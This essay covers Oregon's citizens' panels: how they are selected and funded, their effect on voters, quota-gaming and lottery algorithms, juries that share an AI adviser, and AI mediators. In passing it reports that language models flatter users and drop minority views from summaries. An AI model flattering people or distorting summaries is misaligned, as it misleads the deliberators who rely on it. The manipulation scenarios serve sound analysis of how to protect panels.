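In the US state of Oregon, citizens can put a law to a statewide vote by collecting signatures. Since a trial in 2010, citizens' panels have studied some of these measures and written advice for voters, in a process called the Citizens' Initiative Review. The legislature made the review permanent in 2011 and set up a commission to run it.

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* sets out the legal rules for the panels. The commission chooses 18 to 24 members for each panel to match the state's voters by place of residence, party, voting history and age. They meet for at least 24 hours over three to five consecutive days and receive pay based on the state's average wage. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless most panellists decide otherwise.

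According to Participedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2012), panellists in the five-day version spent the first day practising on an invented measure and the next three on hearings and questions. The panel then agreed on the most important facts, chose the best arguments on each side, and presented its statement in public. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it posts to every registered voter.

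The panel does part of the Athenian Council's work, since a group chosen by lot studies a question before everyone else votes on it. It also gives Oregon's voters a written analysis to read at home, whereas the Athenian agenda listed only the subjects of a meeting. But the Council could draft a proposal, change it or hold it back, and the panel can only comment on a text that the sponsors have already fixed. A campaigner would therefore gain less by capturing the panel than an Athenian politician would have gained by capturing the Council.

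### What the statements did to voters

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combines survey experiments on thirteen panels held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. In total, 10,872 voters, only some of whom had read the panel's statement, judged whether factual claims about a measure were true or false.

Without the statement, 44 per cent of answers were right. Gastil and colleagues say that readers of the statement got about 60 per cent right, but also that correct answers rose by about 10 points, or 23 per cent. The smaller gain is safer to use because it fits the percentages they report. The statement also did better than the state's official guide, but only by 50 per cent to 44. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally.

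The effect varied a lot between claims. Of the 69 claims with enough data, 33 showed a clear gain and 33 did not. On the other three, readers did worse than people who had not seen the statement, but these differences disappeared after a statistical correction for testing so many claims.

Statements can also change votes. *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review*, a report to the legislature, found that people who read the first two statements became much less inclined to support either measure, one imposing longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders and the other setting up a supply system for medical marijuana. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* also found, in a survey experiment, that reading one of these statements changed how people intended to vote. The evaluation concluded that both statements increased knowledge, but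 Gastil and colleagues later found that the one on sentencing did not improve accuracy. If their result is right, that statement persuaded voters without making them better informed.

Most Oregon voters had not heard of the panels in 2010. Participedia reports that the statements changed too few votes to affect either result that year, but might decide a closer contest. Gastil and colleagues report that over forty per cent of Oregon voters now seek out a statement when the pamphlet contains one.

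The experiments took place before chatbots could argue with voters as well as they do now, and none tested whether a statement protects its readers against a persuasive opponent. The statement is useful in that every voter sees the same text and both sides can answer it in public. But a voter might read it once and then spend 15 minutes discussing the measure with a chatbot.

### Why the reviews stopped

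Oregon's law created the panels but gave them no budget. The commission depends on foundations and individual donors, and cannot take money from companies, unions or political committees. No statewide review took place in 2018 or 2020 because there was not enough money (Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office, *Direct Democracy in Oregon*, 2020). Four months before each general election, the commission must decide whether it can afford to hold panels (*ORS 250.149*, Public.Law).

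In a 2017 explainer on the Oregon Legislature's website, a student working with the non-profit group that designed the reviews wrote that well-funded interest groups disliked them because they weakened the effect of paid advertising. To save money, organisers had already cut the process from five days to four and the panel from 24 people to about 20. In 2023 a bill in the Legislature proposed abolishing the commission. The commission still appears in Chapter 250 of the state's statutes, *Initiative and Referendum*.

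Oregon had no citizens' initiative on its November 2026 ballot for a panel to review, because a proposed hunting ban did not collect enough valid signatures and no other campaign submitted any. This was a first for an even-numbered year since 1966 (Ballotpedia, 2026).

### Lying to get onto a panel

Quotas make a panel more representative, but they also give people a reason to lie about themselves. Suppose 400 people volunteer for a panel of 40, and the organisers reserve ten seats for people who left school at sixteen. If only twelve of the volunteers did so, each of them has an 83 per cent chance of a seat, while the other 388 share the remaining thirty seats and each have a chance of about 8 per cent.

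Now suppose that ten of those 388 belong to a campaign group. If they answer honestly, they can expect fewer than one seat between them. If all ten claim to have left school at sixteen, 22 people compete for the ten reserved seats, and the group can expect four or five of them:

10 × 10/22 ≈ 4.5

Random invitations limit this kind of attack, because a group can only use members who happen to be invited. If organisers invite 10,000 people out of a population of five million, a group needs about 5,000 supporters to expect ten invitations. A panel that recruited through an open website would lose this protection, and a campaign could use AI to fill in as many applications as it wanted.

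The choice of program also affects how much a liar can gain. A widely used method, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible. This is fair to people from groups with many volunteers, but Baharav and Flanigan explain that a liar who guesses which combination of traits the panel needs can raise their chance to 100 per cent. Another method, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible. It gives liars little to gain but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

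Their compromise, which they call Goldilocks, picks the lottery that makes this sum as small as it can be:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

If everyone has the same chance of selection, the sum is 2. If the average chance is 10 per cent but the luckiest volunteer has a 40 per cent chance and the unluckiest has 2 per cent, the sum is 40/10 + 10/2 = 9. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks did almost as well as Leximin on the lowest chance and Minimax on the highest. In theory, the advantage that a group of liars can gain shrinks as the pool grows, provided the pool contains plenty of people of every type.

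The public also needs to know that the organisers did not choose the panel themselves. Some organisers publish a list of possible panels, usually 1,000, with the names removed, then pick one in a live lottery. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of being selected by counting the panels that include that person.

De Azevedo and Gölz try to make the draw as unpredictable as possible. Their method amounts to picking forty volunteers at random, checking whether they meet the quotas, and starting again until a valid panel comes up. Doing this literally would take far too long, so they wrote a program that gets the same result faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin unless the organisers add a further constraint, but when the pool is large, the method resists misreporting about as well as any method can.

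Because no one can predict who will be chosen, random selection also makes it harder to bribe or lobby members before the draw. This is why the Athenian courts held their lottery on the morning of the trial. The protection ends once the names are known.

### When jurors share an adviser

A large jury can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a question has a right answer and each of 501 jurors finds it 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average about 301 of them will be right, and the number will usually fall within about 11 of that:

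501 × 0.6 ≈ 301

√(501 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 11

The majority is wrong only if 250 or fewer jurors are right. This happens about three times in a million.

Now suppose that some of the jurors ask the same AI system and vote as it advises. When its advice is wrong, they all vote wrongly, while the other jurors are still right 60 per cent of the time. If *s* is the share of jurors who follow the AI, the expected share of right votes is then 0.6 × (1 − *s*). This falls below half once *s* is more than one sixth, which means at least 84 of 501 jurors.

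| Jurors who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is wrong when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 84 | 51% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 125 | 99.6% |

When the adviser is wrong and just over one sixth of the jurors follow it, the majority is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a quarter follow it, the jury is almost certain to repeat its mistakes. Even if the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, which is much better than any single juror, the jury's accuracy then falls from almost 100 per cent to 90. Anyone who could make the adviser give a wrong answer on one chosen question could also decide the verdict without persuading any of the other jurors.

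Small panels are less accurate to begin with. Under the same assumptions, a panel of 21 is right about 83 per cent of the time. If the adviser is wrong and four members follow its advice, the majority is wrong 55 per cent of the time.

Real jurors are not independent. Athenian jurors heard the same speeches, and an orator who fooled a sixth of them could have had the same effect as the AI adviser, but his opponent knew what he had said and could answer it. Discussion can help in the same way, because a member who has checked a claim can correct the others, but it can also spread a mistake from members who asked the AI to those who did not. As a simple precaution, members could write down their own judgement before consulting any AI system or each other.

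### AI as a mediator

AI can also help panel members agree on shared statements. More than 5,700 people took part in the best-known experiments, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024 and which tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants wrote down their opinions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how strongly people would endorse each draft. The participants then criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that about 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards.

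Enríquez and colleagues think AI could make serious discussion possible for far more people. It can sort thousands of contributions, translate, keep a discussion civil, and prompt participants to reflect before they post, without the cost of a trained moderator for every small group. They accept that language models tend to flatter users, lean towards Western values, and often leave minority views out of summaries, so they want AI kept out of formal decisions.

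*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help the losing side accept a decision. An AI interviewer talked to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on questions such as the minimum wage. The researchers then built a display that showed where each person probably stood on a proposal and let users hear recordings of the experiences behind these views. In an experiment, 181 people saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who had used the display found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them.

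The participants were paid online workers, and the decisions did not affect their lives, so the result may not apply to a real tax or hospital closure. People might also accept a bad decision more readily after hearing sympathetic stories from the winners, so acceptance alone is not evidence that a panel decided well.

### The case against the mediator

Zaghouani summarises several critics who think such systems miss the point of deliberation. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion designed to end in consensus, and that a machine seeking the most acceptable wording may limit people's freedom to reach their own understanding. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise is already a political choice and, in an article with Oleart, argues that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. A chapter in the handbook that Pournaras,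 Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that judgement and responsibility must stay with people.

These are good objections to using AI to write a panel's conclusions, but weaker ones to using it for translation or transcription, which help people take part without suggesting what they should agree on.

Zaghouani proposes keeping the mediator but making it answerable to the participants. Each clause in a draft would link to the contributions it came from. To test a link, the system would rewrite the clause without that contribution and check whether the wording changed. Participants could challenge up to three clauses in each round, with more challenges for members of under-represented groups. The text would have to state any remaining disagreements, and it would need the participants' approval. Nobody has yet tried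 this design on a real panel, and checking every clause would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, reject AI mediators for binding decisions, however well the mediators perform, and compare them to an accurate vote count that nobody can check. Their own proposal deals with the earlier step of choosing which arguments voters see. If 100,000 people submit arguments, nobody can read them all, and whoever makes the selection has a great deal of power. The paper proposes using a published rule instead. The rule ignores the wording of the arguments and uses only public information about who endorsed each one and which ones people have marked as supporting or rebutting others. A voter could recalculate the resulting list and change the weights.

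In about 17,000 simulated runs, the lists showed voters almost as many of the available reasons as the best possible selection would have. But when every participant submitted a real reason, a random list covered just as many. The rule was better than random selection at putting important arguments near the top, and it performed better when many submissions contained no reasons.

The simulated system was vulnerable to a coordinated group that flooded it with similar arguments. The share of the available reasons that a voter saw fell from 81 per cent to 34 per cent, or to 44 per cent if the rule gave less weight to links from the same few authors. Requiring proof of identity would not solve this problem, because the simulated participants were all verified and AI makes it easy for every member of a group to submit dozens of arguments. Limiting the number of submissions per person would help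 more.

### A protected room

A panel could also limit what reaches its members while they are deciding. Organisers could keep the names secret until the panel had finished, and the members could learn only on the last day which of them would vote. Organisers could still let the public check the draw by publishing a list of possible panels with the names removed. All evidence would go to the whole panel, with a reply from the other side, and members would hand in their phones during sessions. If the panel used an AI system, all members would see the same questions and answers, and the advocates could read them and object.

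If the panel met in one room without phones, everyone would hear the same claims, as in an Athenian court, so a private adviser could not influence several members without the others knowing. But members would still bring the opinions they already held, and they would get their phones back every evening unless the panel lived together under supervision. Parents and carers could hardly agree to that, so a strictly protected panel would probably be less representative.

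A closed room also gives more power to the people who run it. They choose the experts, write the background material and decide what counts as relevant. Supporters of Oregon's sentencing measure complained in 2010 that the organisers had not balanced the panel between supporters and opponents, that advocates could not cross-examine other witnesses, and that nobody testified under oath. They had reason to dislike the result, but the complaints about cross-examination and oaths were reasonable, and an Athenian litigant would have understood them. Oregon partly protects against biased organisers by letting advocates comment on the arguments before the panel files them and having panellists evaluate whether the staff were fair. Publishing all the evidence and recordings after the vote would add another check without exposing members to pressure during the process.

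Cost is another obstacle. Fulay and colleagues note that an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Secrecy and supervision would add to that. A government could afford such a panel for a constitutional change but not for every local plan. Replacing moderators and experts with AI would make panels cheaper, but members would then share an AI adviser, which the room was meant to prevent.

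It is also hard to explain why voters should listen to twenty people they did not choose. Gastil and colleagues found that readers learned more from the statements if they already believed that ordinary people could solve problems by talking. The difference was modest, but a campaign could try to increase distrust of the panel instead of answering its findings. Advisory panels raise fewer legitimacy problems because voters can ignore them.

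In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish levels of power for citizens' panels, from giving advice to making decisions that nobody can veto. They warn against giving a panel binding power if its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if the process cannot withstand people trying to manipulate it. By that standard, a government should test a panel against a team trying to influence it with AI before giving the panel binding power. The Oregon experiments measured how well panels inform voters, but not how well panellists resist such pressure.
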